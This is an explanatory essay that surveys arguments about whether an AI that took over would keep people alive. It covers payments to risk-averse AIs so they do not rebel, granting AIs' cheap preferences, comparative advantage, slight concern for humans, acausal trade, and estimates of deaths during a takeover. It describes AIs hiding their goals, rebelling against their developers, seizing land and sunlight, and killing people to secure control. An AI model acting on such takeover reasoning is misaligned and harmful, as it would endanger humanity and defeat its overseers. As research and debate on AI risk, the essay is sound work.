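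This is true for any payment of 394 dollars or more. If the AI discounts future income by 10 percent a year, a payment of about 10 cents a day is enough. An AI that valued each dollar equally would demand 98 percent of the universe at the same odds, and half of it even if the payment were certain. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill put half the world economy at 500 trillion dollars. He compared his proposal to life in rich democracies, where rebellion is rare because people have too much to lose.

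But this AI always gains something from more wealth, so the second premise still holds. The deal works because a rebellion to take resources might fail. If the AI were 99.9 percent sure of winning and only 99 percent sure of being paid, no payment would be large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and want to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their hidden goals or help make later AIs safe.

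Risk aversion also does little to stop an AI from taking resources when it can do so safely. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal 10 dollars with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars. Taking a field that its owners can't defend is more like that low-risk theft than like a gamble on world domination.

Thornley and MacAskill answer the worry about laziness by arguing that an AI would have no reason to abandon this kind of risk aversion. Its choices would satisfy the standard rules of rational choice, so nobody could drain its money by offering it a series of trades. Facing the same gamble many times wouldn't make it bolder. That is a good reply to the claim that such preferences are unstable, but it doesn't explain how to give them to an AI. In *Risk averse AIs*, a forum discussion, one supporter of the proposal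 was unsure that training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make four language models risk-averse. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to act as if the description were always in its instructions. They tested the models on choices between a likely, modest prize and a riskier, much larger one. Two Gemma models did about as well as copies that had the description in their instructions, while two Qwen models improved much less.

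The researchers then changed the form of the questions, for example by removing the list of options. The best of their Qwen models still made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original kind of question. With Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. As side effects, the larger Gemma model became too cautious on close decisions, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. The prizes were all imaginary, and nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

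Alex Mallen proposes something simpler in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). He thinks developers should usually grant an AI's unintended wishes if they take little to satisfy, as long as the developers don't catch it undermining their control. For example, developers could give an AI that wanted high scores in training a nearly perfect score for every task. Suppose this gave it 99 percent of what it could hope for, and it was 95 percent sure the developers would keep their word. It would then rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 94 percent.

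One drawback Mallen sees is that an AI may have mixed motives. If nine-tenths of its motivation takes few resources to satisfy and one-tenth is ambitious, then once the larger part is satisfied, the AI would act on its ambition, though it would still be afraid of losing what it had. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about adding a satiable preference to an insatiable one. Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants, which Mallen thinks is probably the biggest obstacle at present. When he asked the model Claude Opus 4.6, it generally denied having such preferences, and he wasn't sure whether to believe it. He doesn't expect the method to restrain AIs vastly more powerful than people.

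### Trade

People might hope to trade work for sunlight. Comparative advantage is a well-known economic reason to think that even a much more productive partner gains from trade. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
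|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so both countries gain if they trade at two buns per hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia saves one hour of work while Sylvania saves five.

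Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it could save two by seizing Sylvania's land, it would do better to seize it. The arithmetic of comparative advantage can't rule this out, because it assumes that Sylvania's workers and their land will still be there tomorrow. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* criticises the way Yudkowsky uses the theory but makes a related point about its assumptions. In the original model, the trading partners own themselves, and a country that refuses to trade can still support itself. A conqueror could divide the work between two countries just as efficiently, and whether the conquered people benefited would depend on what the conqueror wanted.

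Gains from trade can also be too small to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains that the theory shows that both sides benefit but not how they divide the benefit. An AI would never pay a worker more than it would cost to get the same work from a machine, so a person can live on their wages only if:

power the AI saves by hiring the person > power needed to keep the person alive

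Suppose a machine could do someone's job using 500 watts. The AI would then give at most 500 watts in exchange for the person's work. Growing one person's wheat under lamps takes about 6,300 watts, so this would supply only 8 percent of their food. Wheat in a field needs no lamps, but the AI has other uses for the field. The 730 square metres that feed one person receive about 130 kilowatts of sunlight, which solar panels could turn into about 26 kilowatts of electricity. That would run more than 50 of the machines, so the AI would gain far more from the land than from the labour of the person living on it.

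Something similar happened to horses, whose number fell sharply after the car arrived. Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horses that remained after they stopped being economically useful survive because some people like having them around. *What about the horses* argues that AI won't make human labour worthless. In a response, Matthew Barnett accepted this but held that human labour may still become worth less than it costs to keep a person alive.

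Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, rejects the more general idea that the powerful never trade with the weak because they can steal instead. Stealing from people does have drawbacks, and an AI that was not yet sure of winning a fight might prefer to trade. The example of the field shows how that trade could end once the AI was strong enough and nothing else restrained it.

### Taking has costs too

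Even an indifferent AI would leave a resource alone if it would lose more than it gained by taking it. People could resist, sabotage power stations or destroy what the AI wanted, which would give them some bargaining power. But the AI would never concede more than it would lose by fighting. That amount would shrink as the AI grew stronger, and could well fall below what 8.2 billion people need to live.

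An AI also loses something whenever it uses its machines in one place instead of a better one. It would start with the resources that bring the most for the least effort, such as empty desert or nearby asteroids, and people could be safe for as long as those lasted. If the AI's industry keeps doubling, that time is:

time ≈ doubling time × log2(easier resources ÷ resources already in use)

Deserts and bare rock cover roughly 28 million square kilometres, and solar panels on all of that land could produce about 1,000 terawatts. An industry that started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year would need all of that power in less than six years. Covering the oceans as well would delay its need for farmland by less than another four. If industry doubled only every ten years, the deserts alone would be enough for 56 years, and many people now alive would die of old age before then.

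An AI could use up more distant resources before Earth's, but even a thousand times as much would last only ten more doublings of its resource use. It might never need Earth's farmland, though, if it could grow faster in space.

Sunlight is different because a Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would block it unless the AI acted to prevent that. Sparing Earth would take extra work, so an AI that started with the easiest resources would not protect people from the swarm.

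## How much concern for people would be enough

An indifferent AI would take the resources people need, however small the share, but an AI that cared about people even slightly might not. If sparing people takes a billionth of its resources, the AI only has to care enough to give those up. Disagreement about whether humanity would survive is therefore largely about whether an AI would care that much, and what form its concern would take.

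### A hundred dollars a year

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano made the case for slight concern. By his lowest estimate, sparing humanity would take a trillionth of an AI's resources. He compared this with a trillionth of humanity's income, about 100 dollars a year. He thinks most human societies would willingly spend far more than that on all sorts of things, including protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

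The same conversion works for the other costs of sparing people:

| Share of resources | What an AI would give it up for | Same share of humanity's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | Uploading people, by Greenblatt's estimate | 100 dollars |
| 1 part in 60 billion | A month's delay in spreading to other galaxies | 1,700 dollars |
| 4.5 parts in ten billion | The sunlight that lands on Earth | 45,000 dollars |
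| 1 part in a billion | Greenblatt's upper limit for preserving Earth | 100,000 dollars |
| 1 part in 100,000 | A full view of the Sun through a swarm near Mercury's orbit | 1 billion dollars |
| 20 percent | A decent life for everyone, if the AI has only today's 20 terawatts | 20 trillion dollars |

Slight concern could plausibly be enough for the first four rows. The fifth would take a stronger commitment, though people do spend billions of dollars on conservation. Slight concern could not be enough for the last row, so an AI that cared only a little about people would be dangerous for as long as its industry depended on Earth.

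Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways and that an AI could come by many different routes to care a little about the civilisation that made it, though he doesn't claim that it would be kind. He could accept a probability of such concern as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent. He also considers preferences against people, since even a tiny wish for them to die would matter more to an AI than the few resources it would gain by not sparing them.

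The comparison with human spending has a weakness. Humanity spends money on obscure causes because a few enthusiasts care a great deal about each one and don't need anyone else's permission. A single AI has no such minority unless its different motives each control some of its resources.

Soares replied that he had meant to explain only what an AI with no concern for people would do. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he believes making it care about people themselves, even slightly, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

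### Budgets and best uses

"Caring a little" about people can mean two things, with opposite results. Suppose an AI can reach 20 billion galaxies and would lose 20 of them, or a billionth, by sparing people.

Whether a slight concern for people is enough depends on how an AI acts on it. If sparing people meant giving up 20 galaxies, an AI that set aside a hundred-millionth of its resources to keep them alive might have 200 galaxies for the purpose, and people would live. People would die if the AI instead put each resource to whatever use it valued most, and valued their survival only as much as one extra galaxy for its main aim.

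The two kinds spare people under different conditions:

budget: share set aside for people > cost of sparing

best use: value of people's survival > cost of sparing × total resources

Total resources appear only in the second condition. If the best-use AI could reach fewer than a billion galaxies, it would give up less than one galaxy by sparing people, so it would let them live. This AI becomes more dangerous as the universe available to it grows, contrary to what people expect when they say space is big enough for everyone.

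A best-use AI can still behave like one with a budget if each extra galaxy matters less to it than the last. Suppose its value from its main aim is the logarithm of its resources. Losing a billionth of them then costs it a billionth of a unit of value, however rich it is:

ln(resources) − ln(resources × (1 − 10^-9)) ≈ 10^-9

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accused Greenblatt of confusing the two kinds of caring. The reader gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at 5 dollars and apples at 5 cents. This shopper always buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time. A shopper who wanted a little variety might buy their five favourite fruits, but would still never buy apples if apples ranked tenth. The reader argued that a small motive has no effect by default, and that an AI would need some extra feature for such a motive to affect what it did.

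Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant something stronger than a slight preference. He meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how much could be done with them. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people, because it would have no reason to favour the creatures that happened to be using the matter first. But he pointed out that people often don't think that way, and said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

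That example supports him only in part. Most people who refuse to kill for a galaxy are following a rule against killing, not weighing how much they would give up. An AI with a firm rule like that would spare people even if it had to give up far more than a billionth of its resources, but an AI without one might not give up anything for them.

The reader thought budget-like caring suited people, and minds that settle conflicts between motives by compromise, as parties in a parliament do, but not AIs trained by trial and error to earn rewards. Another reader called budget-like caring a form of scope insensitivity, the human habit of reacting much the same to small and large quantities, and expected a superintelligence to lose the habit because it would make the AI worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt thought an advanced AI might well have preferences that don't grow in proportion to resources.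 No superintelligence exists to examine, so the dispute rests on guesses about how training shapes motives.

What an AI says about people may be poor evidence of what it would do over a long project. The first reader imagined an AI that usually acts on its strongest preference but sometimes on a weaker one. Asked for a quick choice, it might occasionally choose to preserve Earth. If preserving Earth took many steps, however, the AI could change its mind at each one. With a 1 percent chance of choosing Earth at each of five independent steps, it would complete the project only once in ten billion attempts.

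### Competition from other small aims

Even an AI that gives each of its aims a share of its resources may have a great many small aims. If it divided everything equally among a million aims, each would get a millionth of its resources, a thousand times what Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would take. With a billion aims, each would get just enough to preserve Earth. With a trillion, people would get a trillionth, which by his estimate might be enough only for uploads.

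An AI might also have other aims for Earth itself. The reader who raised the peaches listed some it might hold weakly, such as saving Earth's ecosystem, making the planet beautiful, growing its economy or making its inhabitants as law-abiding as possible. Several of these could kill everyone if pursued literally. Greenblatt answers that an AI could do something else with Earth and still keep people alive using few resources, presumably in shelters.

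Concern for other species could also increase the resources an AI would have to set aside. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people couldn't protect them all by building shelters for humans. It would have to keep forests and oceans alive, or recreate them, and a commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought this would make plans to protect people seem to require far more resources. But an AI that preserved the oceans and the climate for other animals would also preserve most of what an open Earth provides for people.

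Greenblatt adds that an AI might have a slight wish to keep people alive but never act on it. He writes that people and organisations rarely do a good job on extremely minor priorities unrelated to their other work. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely for AIs, which might find it easier to fit a small extra task into a huge industrial project.

### Concern that changes people

Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on slight concern for a different reason. They argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference about people. They compare this to the way many people want to preserve nature but, given the power, might remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise preserve an edited version of it.

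They accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI might give a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI could interpret that phrase in many ways. It might grant every wish within a fixed allowance of energy and matter, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart so they couldn't kill each other, then let most of them ruin their own minds with careless wishes. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

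Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and expect an AI would not care about people even this much. They suspect caring a little about every idea one comes across is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal ancestry. They also doubt such concern would survive once an AI started examining and modifying itself.

Their argument is stronger against hopes for a good future than against hopes for survival. People would still be alive if they were held to the values of the 2020s, but might not be if their planet became a paradise for worms. Greenblatt narrows this difference in his estimates by counting someone as killed if an AI turns them into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

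### Leaving existing people alone

An AI could avoid most of these distortions if it cared about what existing people want rather than about some ideal of humanity. Greenblatt thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural. If humans met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not be turned into computers, he doubts that humans would do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. He thinks AIs are reasonably likely to develop a small preference of this sort even if companies make no serious effort to align them beyond what is commercially useful.

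A reader of Soares's essay explained how the preference might arise. An AI trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests matter morally. It wouldn't want to create people if there were none, but it would avoid harming those already here. It would treat a civilisation of octopuses the same way, so nobody would have to teach it to love humans in particular.

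One commenter on Greenblatt's notes called this a very narrow target among all possible minds, and said that if an AI had a decent chance of hitting it, the alignment problem would be 90 percent solved. Another answered that developers are trying to build minds like their own, not picking them at random. The first commenter replied that developers grow AIs through a process they don't fully understand, and can only hope that good behaviour reflects good motives.

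The comparison with humans rests on a single example and isn't wholly reassuring. Another commenter imagined aliens whose conventional morality required them to build a machine that would turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force, and the aliens would object strongly. An AI might similarly respect people's wishes only until it found one it considered terrible.

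Even if this respect is common, a billionth's worth of it would not stop an AI from taking control, because the AI could seize nearly everything and still leave people their small share.

### What happened to chimpanzees

Chimpanzees seem to be a real example of a weaker species surviving because a stronger one cares slightly about it. *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (2024), by benwr and Jeffrey Ladish, asked for evidence about several beliefs held by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. One was that advanced AIs would monopolise every source of energy. Milan W replied in a comment that most people in developed countries want an independent population of chimpanzees to survive, and that without AI the world seems on track to keep one. He suggested that a partly misaligned AI might likewise take everything except Earth, though he described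 that outcome as a spectacular loss for anyone who cares about the rest of the universe.

Chimpanzee population figures are better evidence for the survival of the species than for the survival of its members. Estimates put the wild population at roughly 170,000 to 300,000, compared with perhaps a million in 1900. The western subspecies declined by about 80 percent between 1990 and 2014. If the human population fell by the same proportion as the chimpanzee population has since 1900, only 1.4 to 2.5 billion people would remain.

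Chimpanzees live in scattered parts of a range of about 2.5 million square kilometres. That is 1.7 percent of all land, millions of times more than a billionth, so their decline isn't explained by people leaving them too small a share. A preference for keeping chimpanzees somewhere on Earth does little to protect those in a forest that somebody wants to clear.

Comparing how AIs would treat people with how people treat chimpanzees may make AIs look worse than they would be. Many of the people who want to protect chimpanzees live far from the people who gain by clearing the forest, and neither group controls the other. A single AI in charge of everything could act on its concern without persuading anyone. It would also be far richer than the farmers and hunters who now compete with chimpanzees. If many AIs divided the world, the comparison would be closer, because people living on one AI's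 land would get little help from another's kindness.

### Payment from outside

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. In the simplest case, it later meets aliens who value humans and will buy them. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them, but he thinks people who ask why an AI would kill them are asking about something else.

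A stranger possibility involves agents that never meet the AI. In acausal trade, two parties that can't communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other would respond. Matolcsi (2024) gives a concrete version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose some civilisation like ours succeeds in building an AI that shares its values. It could run many simulations of worlds in which an AI has just taken over, and give ten real planets to every simulated AI that leaves people unharmed. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have to weigh ten planets against the one it gave up. If p is the probability that it is in one, it gains on average when:

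10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true if p is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The AI would also have to bind itself to protect people before it became clever enough to find out where it was.

Matolcsi's offer of ten planets may be too low, because it would compensate the AI only for Earth itself and not for any delay. If protecting people delayed its expansion by a month, the AI would lose more than ten billion stars, and an AI that valued all stars equally would want at least that many in return. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could give up that many.

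Soares doubts that successful civilisations would give up resources to save those that failed. He argues that civilisations starting from our position might almost never succeed. If success needed 75 lucky events in a row, each with even odds, the chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10^22, and the few survivors wouldn't have enough resources to secure even one star for the rest. They might also prefer to spend their resources on themselves, and they wouldn't know what each AI wanted. Matolcsi replies that they could learn what a simulated AI wanted by watching it, that he doesn't believe the odds are nearly that low, and that he would give up resources himself.

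The buyers might also want something other than living, free people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that some would prefer an untouched stored copy, or would keep humans in a zoo out of curiosity. Even so, trade accounts for about 60 percent of Greenblatt's reasons for expecting an AI to care at least slightly, and kindness in the AI's own preferences accounts for about 40 percent.

### Deaths during a takeover

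Slight concern can protect people only from an AI that has little to lose by letting them live. An AI that has not yet secured control could lose everything by sparing them. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of winning from 95 to 96 percent. By sparing them, it would give up, on average, one-hundredth of what it would gain by winning, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. If the killing improved its chances by only one in a million, it would still give up a thousand times as much as a billionth by sparing them.

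Weaker AIs are the most dangerous in this respect because they are less certain of winning. Christiano writes that such an AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or might be unable to ensure people were harmless without killing them. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt points out that the more rogue AIs there are in different situations, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass killing, for example by releasing a pandemic.

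It is very uncertain how many people a takeover would kill. Greenblatt thinks it could be most of humanity or almost nobody. He notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing many people could provoke a stronger response, while an AI might do better to build up its power gradually. It might also want human allies for a while. One commenter objected that coup leaders spare people partly because they want subjects to rule over, which an AI would not need.

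Another commenter feared that an AI with enough robots would start a nuclear war, since the bombs would harm people more than machines. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity (a quarter is about 2 billion people), including deaths from the cold that followed. The commenter accepted that his information was out of date.

An AI might also actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, though humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it could end up with strong preferences about them. Slight kindness wouldn't prevent this either, because the stronger preference would outweigh it.

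### How likely people would be to survive

All the estimates that follow are conditional on an AI takeover and don't include the chance of one happening. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thought AI indifference to people was a less likely cause than conflict between AIs, killing by weak AIs during a takeover, or AI preferences that happened to be incompatible with human survival.

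In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave a 50 percent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. That made extinction about 33 percent likely. He later edited the comment to give about a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent would die and a 40 percent chance that more than half would.

His 2025 notes build up an estimate from separate causes. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from trade. He gives about a 20 percent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, because of impatience, competition or mistakes:

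0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

That leaves roughly a 30 percent chance that slight concern fails to protect people from industrial expansion. He lowers this to about 25 percent because some AIs might care much more than slightly and others might not want to expand quickly. He then adds the other causes:

| Cause of death | Toll short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction | 15 percent |
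| An AI that wants to kill or alter people | 8 percent chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | A quarter of people die on average, if industry has not already caused extinction | 5 percent |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 percent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the average share of people killed is:

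0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and one commenter doubted that anyone knows enough to put numbers on it. Separating the causes of death is still useful because it shows how much of the danger slight concern could remove. Even if slight concern always prevented deaths from industry, his other figures would leave nearly a 10 percent chance of extinction and about a quarter of humanity dead on average from the takeover alone.

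In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and of the chance that it would cause something like extinction to about 25 percent. He saw about a 35 percent chance that an AI would, for its own reasons, care enough about people to give up more than one ten-billionth of its resources. He didn't give a new total, but if his estimates for the other causes stayed the same, the overall chance of extinction would rise to about a third.

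Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on their website, they accept that survival is possible but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if an all-powerful AI had no concern for people and nobody rewarded it for sparing them. If he didn't think either of these motives was likely, his estimate would be close to theirs.
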